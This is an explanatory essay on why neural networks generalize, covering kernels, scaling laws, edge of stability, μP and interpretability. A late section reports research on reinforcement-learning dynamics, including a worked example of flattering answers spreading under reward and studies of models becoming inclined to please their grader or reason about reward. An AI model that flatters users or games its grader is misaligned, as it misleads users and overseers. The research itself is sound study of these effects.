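The kernel method can also learn in stages. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the first two terms reveal x₁ and x₂, which make x₃ easier to find, and then x₄. The number of examples proven to suffice is smaller for the kernel method than for networks by a factor of √d when each term adds at most one new variable, as here, but larger by the same factor when some term must add several at once. In experiments, the kernel method usually did better than networks and was never much worse.

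So learning features does not require a neural network. But these are artificial problems, in which the method only has to find and stretch a few relevant variables. A related method, the recursive feature machine, can also learn combinations of variables. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) describes how this method multiplies the inputs by a learned matrix before applying a standard kernel. In a photograph, the relevant pixels move with the object, so no single stretching of the input is enough. Wilson argues in favour of networks that the notion of distance they learn varies across the input space, and that this is notoriously hard to achieve by other means.

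### Learning from the prompt

Large language models can also learn a task after training, from examples in the input, without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if the input is "chat: cat, chien: dog, oiseau:", a model may continue with "bird", although nobody trained it on that list or told it to translate.

Wilson notes that a Gaussian process does something close to this, because it makes predictions from new examples without changing its kernel. But it applies one notion of similarity to everything. Wilson compares a trained language model to a large collection of Gaussian processes with different kernels, where a suitable combination is used for each input. He offers no evidence that models work this way inside.

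Language models trained on text can also forecast numerical data. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023), Gruver, Finzi and colleagues wrote series of measurements as strings of digits and had language models continue them. GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 forecast about as well as models built for forecasting and trained on the series in question, and sometimes better. Gruver and colleagues attribute this partly to the language models' preference for simple and repetitive continuations, which suits data with regular seasonal patterns.

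The ability has limits. GPT-4 could do worse than GPT-3, because it splits numbers into tokens differently and was poorly calibrated. *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) notes that models used this way may do worse than models fine-tuned for a specialized forecasting task. Web text also contains many lists of numbers, so the models were probably trained on something like a time series.

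### No free lunch

According to a well-known group of theorems, such breadth should be impossible. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that, for problems with two possible labels, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on unseen inputs, 50%, if every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely.

The proof is mostly counting. If two inputs remain unseen, there are four ways to label them, all consistent with the training data. Any method's predictions get both labels right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in the last, for an average of one out of two. A method that does well on some problems must therefore do badly on others, and many practitioners concluded that each type of problem needs its own specially designed model.

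Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the theorem averages over the wrong problems. If all labellings are equally likely, almost all of them are random noise, which no short file can reproduce. But Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of CIFAR-10 and many other datasets to far below the size that random labels would need. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) had already shown that some learning algorithms outperform others on average if simpler problems are more likely.

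They also argue that networks share this preference for simplicity, and give three kinds of evidence:

- **Misplaced architectures.** They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. Neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other, yet the networks predicted well, and bounds based on their compressed size came close to the actual test error.
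- **Trained language models.** They generated number sequences from short formulas. For instance, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences a higher probability.
- **Untrained language models.** GPT-2 with random weights also favoured repetitive strings of bits, so the preference does not come only from reading human text.

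Neural networks can learn a wide range of problems, but they are not universal learners. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot run many short programs that would generalize well.

### Simple in what language?

A philosophical objection is that this explanation may rely too heavily on the idea of simplicity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, accept that networks tend towards certain solutions, but they know of no theorem connecting an individual model's simplicity to good predictions. Classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models. A single model's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. In Wilson's polynomial example, rescaling the powers of x changed which curve had the smallest coefficients. *Solomonoff induction*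 (2026) adds that every method of prediction favours simplicity in some language.

The file-size bound limits the error of an individual short program, so it may look like a counterexample. Sterkenburg and colleagues correctly answer that the bound is tight only if some model that fits the data is short in a language chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the data. Goldblum and colleagues have good evidence that the assumption holds for many datasets, but this evidence does not explain why it holds.

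A preference for simplicity can also mislead a network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the labels it leaves unexplained. Suppose that recognizing ships by blue water takes 100 bits to describe and leaves half a bit per picture unexplained, while recognizing them by their hulls takes 1,000 bits and leaves a tenth of a bit. The water rule has the smaller total up to 2,250 pictures, and the hull rule has the smaller total beyond that. More data helps in this case, but it could also lead a network from a simple, reliable feature to a complicated, unreliable one. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the order this account predicts.

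### What the data contribute

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to explain why simplicity works. The first is to say that the world is simple, which is too general to explain much. The second is to say that people make data simple when they collect and classify them. For example, someone who sorts photographs into ten named classes has already organized them around differences that people can see. The third is to look for specific structure in each field. They cite Robert Batterman and James Woodward (2025), who argue that networks succeed on natural images because of particular statistical regularities in how pixels vary together.

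Recent theory mostly takes this third route. It starts from the curse of dimensionality. With ten brightness levels and d pixels there are 10^d possible pictures, so no dataset could cover them. But if the answer is a sum of contributions from patches of three pixels, each patch has only 1,000 possible states. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, proves that infinitely wide convolutional networks can exploit this locality. Favero also studies hierarchical data, in which small parts form larger ones as in a grammar, and finds that the number of examples needed grows only as a power of the dimension. The theory predicts an abrupt change at a certain point in the process by which some models generate data. This change appeared in experiments on images and text, which supports the idea that natural data have such a hierarchy.

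Hierarchy would also explain why depth helps. The product x₁x₂x₃x₄ has degree 4 in the inputs, but if one layer computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, the next layer only has to learn a degree-2 product. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) uses a simplified model of training to propose that deep networks generally work this way, with each layer selecting the features most related to the labels.

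None of this contradicts the no-free-lunch theorems. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) calls such successes "inexpensive lunches", because the structure is already in the data and the network uses some of its examples to find it. Where the data lack suitable structure, learned features may not help. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) maps out when features learned in one training step outperform the network's initial features, and stresses that this depends on the data distribution. It is still unknown which properties of real data matter most, and Simon and colleagues list this question among the field's open problems.

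### Paths between solutions

If the same network is trained twice from different random starting weights, the two runs end at different weights. The loss is usually high halfway between them, so researchers used to picture each solution as the bottom of its own valley. In 2018 two groups, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, found that simple curved paths connect such solutions and that the training loss stays close to zero along them, a property called mode connectivity.

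A model with two parameters shows how a curved path of exact fits can join two solutions even when the straight line between them does not. Let the prediction be a²x₁ + b²x₂, and let the only training example be x = (1, 1) with label 1. The settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) for (a, b) both fit exactly. Halfway between them, at (½, ½), the prediction is ½, so the model does not fit. But every point on the circle a² + b² = 1 fits, and a quarter of that circle joins the two solutions.

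The solutions on this path are different models. For the new input (1, 0), the model at one end predicts 1 and the model at the other predicts 0. Wilson stresses that a network's settings along a path also give different predictions on test inputs, so they are not just the same function with its neurons relabelled.

Some older methods also have connected solutions. In linear regression with more features than data points, any weighted average of two exact fits is also an exact fit, so a straight line of solutions joins them. Connectivity is surprising in neural networks because nothing about their irregular loss guaranteed a path. Wilson adds that researchers have since reported mode connectivity in at least one other type of model. The discovery answers an old objection to deep learning, that training would get stuck in isolated minima of varying quality. It also has practical uses, such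 as averaging the weights of several solutions to get a better one, but it does not explain why the solutions predict well.

### Fitting a curve or teaching a student

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that lists of special features understate the difference between neural networks and older methods. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak grants that the mathematics and code of deep learning look just like fitting a statistical model, but argues that the process is more like teaching mathematics to a student.

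Barak finds that networks that first learn a representation from unlabelled data, for example by filling in missing parts of pictures, learn more like a student than like a classical model. In classical model fitting, mixing data from two sources makes the task harder, and more data brings smaller and smaller improvements. A student who practises algebra as well as calculus gets no worse at calculus, may suddenly grasp a concept, and acquires skills that are useful elsewhere. Similarly, varied data help these networks, some abilities appear abruptly as the models grow, and a simple linear classifier on top of the representation is enough for many tasks. Barak and colleagues also joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with labels. The combined network lost little accuracy, which suggests that both kinds of training produce similar representations.

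On this view, the dispute over overparametrization is irrelevant. Large language models are not overparametrized, since they train on more data than they have parameters, but Barak finds them just as mysterious. Barak thinks networks are special because they are big in absolute terms, and quotes the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different".

Barak is right that the theory of fitting a single function to a single dataset leaves out much of what makes networks useful. But Barak's contrast is explicitly with textbook statistics, and newer statistical theory covers some of the student's behaviour. Damian and colleagues prove, for example, that a network that has learned the relevant directions from one task needs far fewer examples for the next. The evidence for sudden new abilities was also thin when Barak wrote, and Barak notes that the essay's graphs cover only three model sizes.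 Barak does not offer the student as a complete theory and doubts that one exists.

### Kind or degree

Models with fixed features cannot learn representations at all, so neural networks differ from them in kind. Barzilai's theorem shows that adding more fixed features is no practical substitute. Methods that learn their kernels do learn representations, but less well than networks, so that difference is one of degree. It is large for images, sound and text, and Wilson says it is "not entirely clear why" networks are so efficient there.

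In-context learning is harder to classify as a difference of degree or of kind. Older methods could also condition on new examples without changing the model, so the mechanism differs only in degree. But no earlier method could continue both a translation exercise and a series of temperatures, so what a user can do with a single model differs in kind. Breadth across datasets is more clearly a difference of degree, since any method with a suitable preference for simplicity would have it to some extent. Mode connectivity is a property of irregular loss surfaces, and the question of whether separate minima are connected does not arise for models whose loss is bowl-shaped.

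A difference of degree can still be poorly understood. Wilson's linear models reproduce double descent and can fit noise, but their features are fixed, so we cannot use them to predict which features a network will learn from a given set of pictures.

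## The case for a new theory of training

Neither Wilson's linear models nor the file-size bounds explain what training will produce. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued for a mathematical theory that would do so by describing how the weights change during training. They named it learning mechanics because the problem resembles one in physics. A network moves through the space of its parameters as an object moves through ordinary space, the gradient acts like a force, and training ends near a low point of the loss.

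Proponents of a new theory of training don't dispute Wilson's view that neural networks favour simple solutions, and they think good generalization is probably linked to compressing the data. But they want to know how the architecture, the data and the learning rule produce that preference. Classical theory works best for models with a bowl-shaped loss and few parameters, and neural networks have neither.

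### Averages instead of guarantees

A worst-case bound must hold for every source of data, but Simon and colleagues want to predict what typically happens. The formula for noise in least squares was such a prediction. Some training sets give more error than it predicts and some less, and it may fail if the features have a different distribution. But its answer is close to what an experimenter would measure, whereas the VC bound for Zhang and colleagues' classifier was vacuous.

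An average-case theory has to assume something about the data, and it can't provide a guarantee for a particular model. Simon and colleagues accept both limitations. They want a theory that starts from the actual training procedure and makes numerical predictions that experiments can check, with stated limits on where it applies. They expect it to fail for many small or hand-built networks. It would also describe only coarse quantities such as test loss.

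Their case rests on five lines of evidence: networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits in which large networks become simple, empirical laws, a theory of training settings, and behaviour that recurs across very different models.

### A network with two weights

The simplest network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. Without a ReLU, it multiplies the input by a weight a and then by a weight b:

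f(x) = abx

Let the correct rule be y = sx, where s is the strength of the pattern, and let the inputs have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Half the average squared error is then ½(s − ab)². If the training steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, gradient descent gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b gives the same right-hand side, so a² and b² grow at the same rate and a² − b² never changes. Weights that start equal therefore stay equal. Write u for the product ab, which is what the network has learned so far. By the product rule,

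du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows until it runs out of room. Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because little is left to learn. Starting from u₀, the network has learned half the pattern at time

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) ÷ 2s

Starting from u₀ = 0.001, a network learns half of a pattern of strength 1 by time 3.5 and half of one of strength 0.1 by time 23. At time 4.6, it has learned about 90% of the strong pattern and 2.5% of the weak one.

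The order of learning depends on having two layers. A model with a single weight w follows dw/dt = s − w. Starting from zero, it learns half of any pattern, strong or weak, by time 0.7. With two layers, if the starting size u₀ is one millionth, the wait for the strong pattern doubles to 6.9, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes only 2.2. Small starting weights therefore produce a long flat stretch followed by a comparatively sudden rise.

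Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the general case in 2014. In a network with many inputs and outputs, a pattern is a combination of inputs that tends to occur with a combination of outputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the task, the network behaves like many copies of the two-weight network, one per pattern, and learns the strongest patterns first. If noise mostly shows up as weak patterns, a network will have learned little of it when training stops early. At time 10, the two-weight network would have learned practically all of the strong pattern and 7% of the weak one. It is still a hypothesis that real networks generalize for this reason.

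A linear network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so the result may not carry over to ordinary networks. There is some evidence that it does, at least roughly. Ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learned in three stages to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Then it headed for the top-left region but passed through the cheese when it could. In the last stage it went straight to the cheese. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody has a general solvable model of deep networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights.

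### Infinitely many neurons

Real networks are wide, and some of their behaviour becomes simpler as the width grows. Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons that adds up the neurons' outputs and divides by √n, a common choice that keeps random starting weights from producing huge totals. The network's output can change by about 1 when each neuron's output changes by only about 1/√n, because n changes of that size, each divided by √n, add up to 1. With a million neurons, each changes by about a thousandth. As n goes to infinity, the change in each neuron shrinks to zero, but the network still learns to fit the data.

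Theorists call this lazy training. Since the network now behaves like a model with fixed features, they can calculate its expected test error quite accurately from its kernel and the structure of the data, but the network can't learn features.

The fix is to divide by n instead of √n. The n changes then have to add up to n, so each neuron must change by about 1, however wide the network is. This is the "rich" regime, and theorists have since extended it to networks of any depth. An experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce shows both regimes at a finite width. The experimenters trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to match one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that mattered. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved.

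This work relies on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the idea that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. If so, finite size saves money but generally reduces accuracy. Finding a general benefit of finite size that nothing else can provide would refute the hypothesis.

### A power law with an unexplained exponent

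The best-known empirical law concerns test loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that with ample data the loss was roughly

loss = (constant ÷ number of parameters)^0.076

The exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly as models grow. Using ten times as many parameters lowers the loss by 16%, and halving it takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Similar laws hold for the amounts of data and computation.

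Engineers can fit such a curve to small models and use it to forecast the performance of a much larger one. But the exponent of 0.076 comes from the fit, and Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably calculate such exponents in advance for realistic models. Some proposed explanations rely on the number of dimensions along which the data actually vary, and others on power laws in how often different skills are useful. The exponents do not look like the simple fractions that a basic argument about dimensions might produce.

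The lack of a theory has had practical consequences. Kaplan's group recommended making a model about 5.5 times as large when given ten times as much computation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the question with different training schedules and recommended making it about 3.2 times as large, using the rest of the budget for more data. Both groups had fitted smooth curves to their own experiments. A theory of which training details affect the curve might have exposed the problem sooner.

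### Curvature that stops at a predictable value

The edge of stability is a law about the path of training. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and a loss of ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, the multiplier is −0.9, so θ changes sign at every step but shrinks toward zero. With a curvature of 21, the multiplier is −1.1, and after 50 steps θ is 117 times as far from zero as at the start. The boundary between shrinking and growing is at a curvature of 2/η, which is 20 here.

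The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using the full dataset at every step. In each case the sharpness rose to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered at or just above that value. If the loss were quadratic, training would have diverged once the sharpness passed 2/η.

The two-weight network gives an idea of why it doesn't. Its exact fits all have ab = s, and the sharpness at each is a² + b², so lopsided fits are sharper. In continuous time a² − b² stays constant, but a real step of gradient descent multiplies it by

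1 − η²(s − ab)²

The larger the error, the more each step evens out the weights (as long as η times the error stays below 1). Suppose training starts near a very lopsided fit, with s = 1, a = 5, b = 0.21 and a step size of 0.1. The sharpness is about 25, above the limit of 20, and the error grows from 0.05 to about 4 over the first 12 steps. By then the swings have made the weights much less lopsided, so the error shrinks again and the network settles at a fit with a sharpness of about 12.8.

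Alex Damian and others worked out a general version of this in 2022, in which the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. In real networks, something also keeps driving the sharpness up, so it hovers near the limit instead of dropping well below it. Researchers have proved that this upward drift occurs in linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation of it for ordinary ones.

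Cohen and colleagues later averaged out the oscillations and described the remaining path as smooth descent with a penalty on curvature. Simon and colleagues report that the predicted path closely matches experiments on realistic networks. So far the full account covers only training without random batches, which is rarely used for large models. It is also unclear how the curvature affects the features a network learns and why flatter solutions sometimes generalize better.

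### Settings that carry over from small models

Training a large model requires choosing many settings, called hyperparameters, such as the step size and the starting scale of the weights. A bad choice can waste an expensive run, and the best step size for a small model is usually wrong for a large one.

The analysis of wide networks suggests how to adjust the step size for width. In the rich regime the output is a sum divided by the width n, so each neuron's gradient is proportional to 1/n. For the neuron to move by the same amount at every width, the step size has to grow in proportion to n. If 2 is the best step size for a two-layer network with 200 neurons, the rule suggests 20 for one with 2,000. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out such rules for deep networks of nearly any design and called the result the Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP.

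In 2022 Yang and colleagues tested μP on transformers of different widths trained on Wikipedia text. Under the usual conventions, the best step size fell as the models got wider, but under μP it hardly changed. Engineers could therefore tune a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and reuse its settings on a wide one. Imbue, an AI company where Simon works, wrote in its announcement of the paper that developers now use μP to train production-scale language models.

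The theory describes what happens as a model's width goes to infinity, but the width of a real model is far smaller than the size of its dataset. The theory guarantees that the best settings eventually stop changing as width grows, but it doesn't predict how soon. In practice they stop changing early, and researchers have only begun to explain why.

### Different models, similar results

The last line of evidence is that very different models often end up alike. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment in which diffusion models with different architectures, given the same noise, produced nearly identical pictures. Language models and image models also represent things in more similar ways as they improve, although one kind is trained on text and the other on pictures.

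How similar two models look depends on the measure. Suppose one model places "cat", "dog" and "ship" at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 4 and 9. In both, "cat" and "dog" are each other's nearest neighbours and the nearest neighbour of "ship" is "dog", so the models agree perfectly when compared by nearest neighbours. But "dog" is nine times as far from "ship" as from "cat" in the first model, and only 1.25 times as far in the second. Recent work has found that the apparent convergence of large models depends heavily on the choice of measure, and Simon and colleagues list finding the right one as an open problem.

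### Which came first, the theory or the measurement?

A theory earns more credit for predicting a result than for accommodating it afterwards, and the evidence is mixed on this point.

| Result | What came first | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise learning | Exact solution for linear networks, then matching experiments | Ordinary networks behave similarly, but the solution does not cover them |
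| Lazy training | Calculation for infinite width, whose outcome surprised theorists | It leaves out feature learning |
| Scaling laws | Measurement | Exponents are fitted |
| Edge of stability | Measurement, though the boundary 2/η was textbook material | The rise in sharpness is unexplained for ordinary networks |
| μP | Calculation, then successful transfer | Why it works so well at ordinary widths |
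| Similar representations | Measurement | Explanations are partial |

μP is the best example of a prediction made in advance, because theorists derived the rule before anyone had tuned large models with it. A scaling law also makes real forecasts, but it does so by extending a line. Simon and colleagues reply that Kepler's and Boyle's laws began the same way, as regularities that physicists explained only later. That is true, although plenty of regularities never got such an explanation, and they concede that most quantities one can measure in a network follow no simple law.

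### Alchemy and steam engines

The dispute over whether deep learning needs a theory became public in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at the field's main conference, now called NeurIPS. Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists produced useful metals, dyes and glass, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi did not want medicine and public debate to depend on such methods. In one of his examples, gradient descent on a two-layer linear network made quick progress and then almost stopped, far from the best fit. The patterns in the task differed enormously in strength. In the two-weight model, the waiting time for a pattern of strength s grows roughly as 1/s, so the wait for a very weak pattern can look like the end of training.

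Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He thought inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also thought insisting on theory first could do harm, since researchers had neglected neural networks for over a decade partly because the networks lacked the guarantees that other methods had.

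Simon and colleagues also use the steam engine, but to argue that theory is worth having once the machine exists. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot's analysis of 1824 led to a limit on the efficiency of any heat engine. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, an engine can convert at most 21% of the heat it absorbs into work. Tinkering could not have established that limit, and thermodynamics later explained much besides engines. LeCun and Simon's group are both right about the history, since engineers managed for a century without the theory and it was valuable when it came. But the history can't show that deep learning will get a theory, because people remember the crafts that became sciences better than those that didn't.

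More than eight years after Rahimi's speech, Simon and colleagues still described the training of large models as more alchemy than science, and they admitted that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They answer several objections:

- **The field has had decades.** They reply that the successes worth explaining are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades.
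- **Solvable models are too primitive to say much about large language models.** They agree that a full theory of such models is a long way off, but point to parts that are already useful, including scaling laws, μP and some newer optimizers.
- **The structure of data matters more than the dynamics of training.** They think a theory needs both.
- **AI will work out the theory before people do.** They doubt that AI will do so alone, and add that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory that humans can follow.

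The second reply is weaker than it looks. Scaling laws are useful, but they are measurements, and engineers could have found the μP rules by trial and error on models of several sizes. The theory's contribution was a reason to expect one rule to work for many designs.

The objection about data is the most serious, because some of the programme's own evidence supports it. If different architectures trained on the same pictures generate the same new pictures, the explanation probably lies more in the pictures than in the architectures. The equation for the solvable network shows that it learns strong patterns first, but someone still has to measure the data to find out which patterns are strong. Nobody knows how to list the relevant patterns in photographs or text in advance, and without such a list the theory can explain why learning happens in steps but can't predict the next step.

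### A test on current training methods

Most of these results concern networks that learn from labelled examples. Developers of language models now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers would like to know which habits the model will pick up during this training.

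Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 3, 2026). It splits the change in how often a model shows a trait into separate training pressures, each of which they can measure. They checked it on language models in several reinforcement-learning setups. They hope to find out which pressures make misaligned traits (those that conflict with what developers intend) more common, so that developers can deal with the cause.

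An equation from evolutionary biology shows how such accounting works. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and these receive an average reward of 0.7 while the rest receive 0.5. The overall average is 0.54. If training multiplied the probability of each answer in proportion to its reward, flattery would rise to 0.2 × 0.7 ÷ 0.54, or about 26%. George Price showed in 1970 that this kind of selection changes a trait's average by the trait's covariance with fitness (here, reward) divided by the average fitness. In this example that is 0.032 ÷ 0.54, the same rise of about 6 percentage points. This can happen even if the grader doesn't reward flattery itself, as long as flattering answers tend to be better in some other way.

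*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested Price's equation on a model small enough to calculate everything exactly. Reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait being studied was only correlated with that quality. The equation closely matched the changes in the trait as the researchers varied the strength of the correlation and the trait's initial frequency. This match is unsurprising, because under pure selection Price's equation is true by definition. It gives the next change from a covariance already measured. Forecasting a whole training run would also require knowing how that covariance will change.

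*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, tries to supply this with a toy model. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about the reward or does not, and both approaches improve with practice. In the simplest version, with a constant advantage g for reasoning about reward, the share p of such attempts would follow

dp/dt = g p(1 − p)

This is the logistic equation again. If one attempt in 1,000 starts out this way and g is 0.2, the share reaches half at time 35. The essay's main hypothesis is that more varied training favours this habit, if the habit helps on average and carries over between environments at least as well as task-specific skills do. In the essay's simulations, a habit that was rarer at the start needed more environments to win, and the relation was nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes. The essay acknowledges that it makes unrealistic assumptions, for instance that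 getting better at a task in one way does not help with the other, and proposes experiments on small language models to test them.

Direct evidence about real models is still patchy. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce an earlier finding by Apollo and OpenAI that reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to please its grader. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after that stage of training. This is only one model, and the toy model does not imply that every training run produces this tendency. But a useful theory should eventually explain why one model acquired it and another did not.

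A simpler regularity already allows good forecasts. According to *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), one component of the change in a model's weights accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and it grows in a straight line during training. The component is "rank-1", meaning that it is the product of one column of numbers and one row, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix it can be described with about 8,000 numbers instead of 17 million. By extrapolating the line from an early part of training, the researchers produced a final model up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. They found the pattern in eight language models and seven training algorithms. This is the sort of simple law that Simon and colleagues hope for, though the researchers found it by measurement and it still needs an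 explanation.

### New science or applied mathematics?

There is a good case that learning mechanics is ordinary applied mathematics. The logistic equation dates from the 19th century, and numerical analysts knew the limit of 2/η long before anyone measured it in a network. Price's equation comes from biology, and the argument about √n is the one behind the central limit theorem. Physicists have studied simple networks with the tools of statistical mechanics since the 1980s. Frigg and Reiss said that simulation raises few new philosophical problems, and they could say the same of learning mechanics. For example, readers can follow the argument about two weights without a new idea of what an explanation is.

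The case for a new theory is that knowing the equations of training is different from knowing what they imply. The equations of fluid flow are about two centuries old, yet turbulence is still an active field of study. Simon and colleagues mention the Reynolds number, which combines a fluid's speed, density and viscosity with the width of a pipe. Engineers can use it to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent without solving the equations. The distinction between lazy and rich training plays a similar role for networks, and researchers didn't have it until about 2018. Experiments also play a larger role here than in most applied mathematics. Researchers discovered the edge of stability by training networks and observing them, rather than by deriving it from the rule for gradient descent, although the rule implies it.

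So far learning mechanics uses old mathematics and some new concepts, as thermodynamics did when it began. Thermodynamics became a science in its own right because a small set of quantities, such as temperature and entropy, is enough to predict what a system will do whatever it is made of. Learning mechanics has candidates for such quantities, including sharpness and the scale of a network's output, but it has no set that predicts what a network will learn from a given body of text. Even a complete set would describe a network only in aggregate, and Simon and colleagues leave the meaning of the network's internal parts to mechanistic interpretability.

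## Whether a trained network can be read

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network by what its internal parts compute. Chris Olah (2022), a leading researcher in the field, compares this to reverse-engineering a program from its compiled code. The network's parameters correspond to the code, and its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, correspond to the contents of the program's memory. A neuron is then like one location in memory, and one might hope to learn what it stands for. For several years many researchers thought neurons were too muddled for this to work, but some of them changed their minds in late 2026.

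### What a neuron in a language model does

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token it reads, and each layer adds to those numbers. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. If the stream had only three numbers and the neuron's vector were (0, 2, −1), an activation of 3 would add (0, 6, −3), and an activation of −1 would add (0, −2, 1). To understand the neuron, we need to know what makes it active and how its vector affects the rest of the model.

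The activation can be negative because neurons in many recent models calculate two weighted sums of the stream, pass the first through a smoothed version of ReLU, and multiply the results. If the first sum is 3 and the second is −2, the activation is about −5.7. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity its poles, and the two poles can have different functions.

Researchers usually guess a neuron's function by running the model on a lot of data, collecting the examples that activate the neuron most, and looking for what they have in common. Sometimes the examples seem to have nothing in common. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

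### Too many concepts for the neurons

In 2022 Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which became the leading explanation of why one neuron responds to unrelated concepts. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores several concepts in the same neurons when it has more concepts than neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together could mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this code holds no more concepts than one per neuron would, but 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs.

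The drawback is interference. If a picture shows a cat on a chair, all three neurons fire, and the code wrongly indicates bread as well. The code therefore works only if few concepts occur together. Most concepts are rare, so this is a reasonable assumption.

Superposition is one possible cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe, and the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes others. For example, a neuron can respond to both cats and cars even when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Suppose "cat" adds 1 to each of two neurons, while "car" adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The first neuron then responds to both concepts, but they don't interfere, because half the sum of the two activations gives the strength of "cat" and half the difference gives the strength of "car".

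### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, looking at single neurons is hopeless, and the concepts have to be separated first. Researchers built sparse autoencoders for this. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller piece of machinery that takes a list of activations x and rewrites it as a combination of features, of which there are usually many more than there are neurons:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df

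Here f lists the strengths of the features, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and training adjusts E, b and D to make the following loss small:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. Suppose the activations are (1, 1, 0), the code for "cat" above. Two features that each stand for one neuron could reproduce this with strengths of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71, 0) could do it with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty favours the one with the lower total, the single feature that stands for "cat".

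In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. In 2024, Anthropic scaled it up to Claude Sonnet, then its mid-sized model. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* describes the result as a map of millions of concepts, which researchers could strengthen or weaken to change the model's answers.

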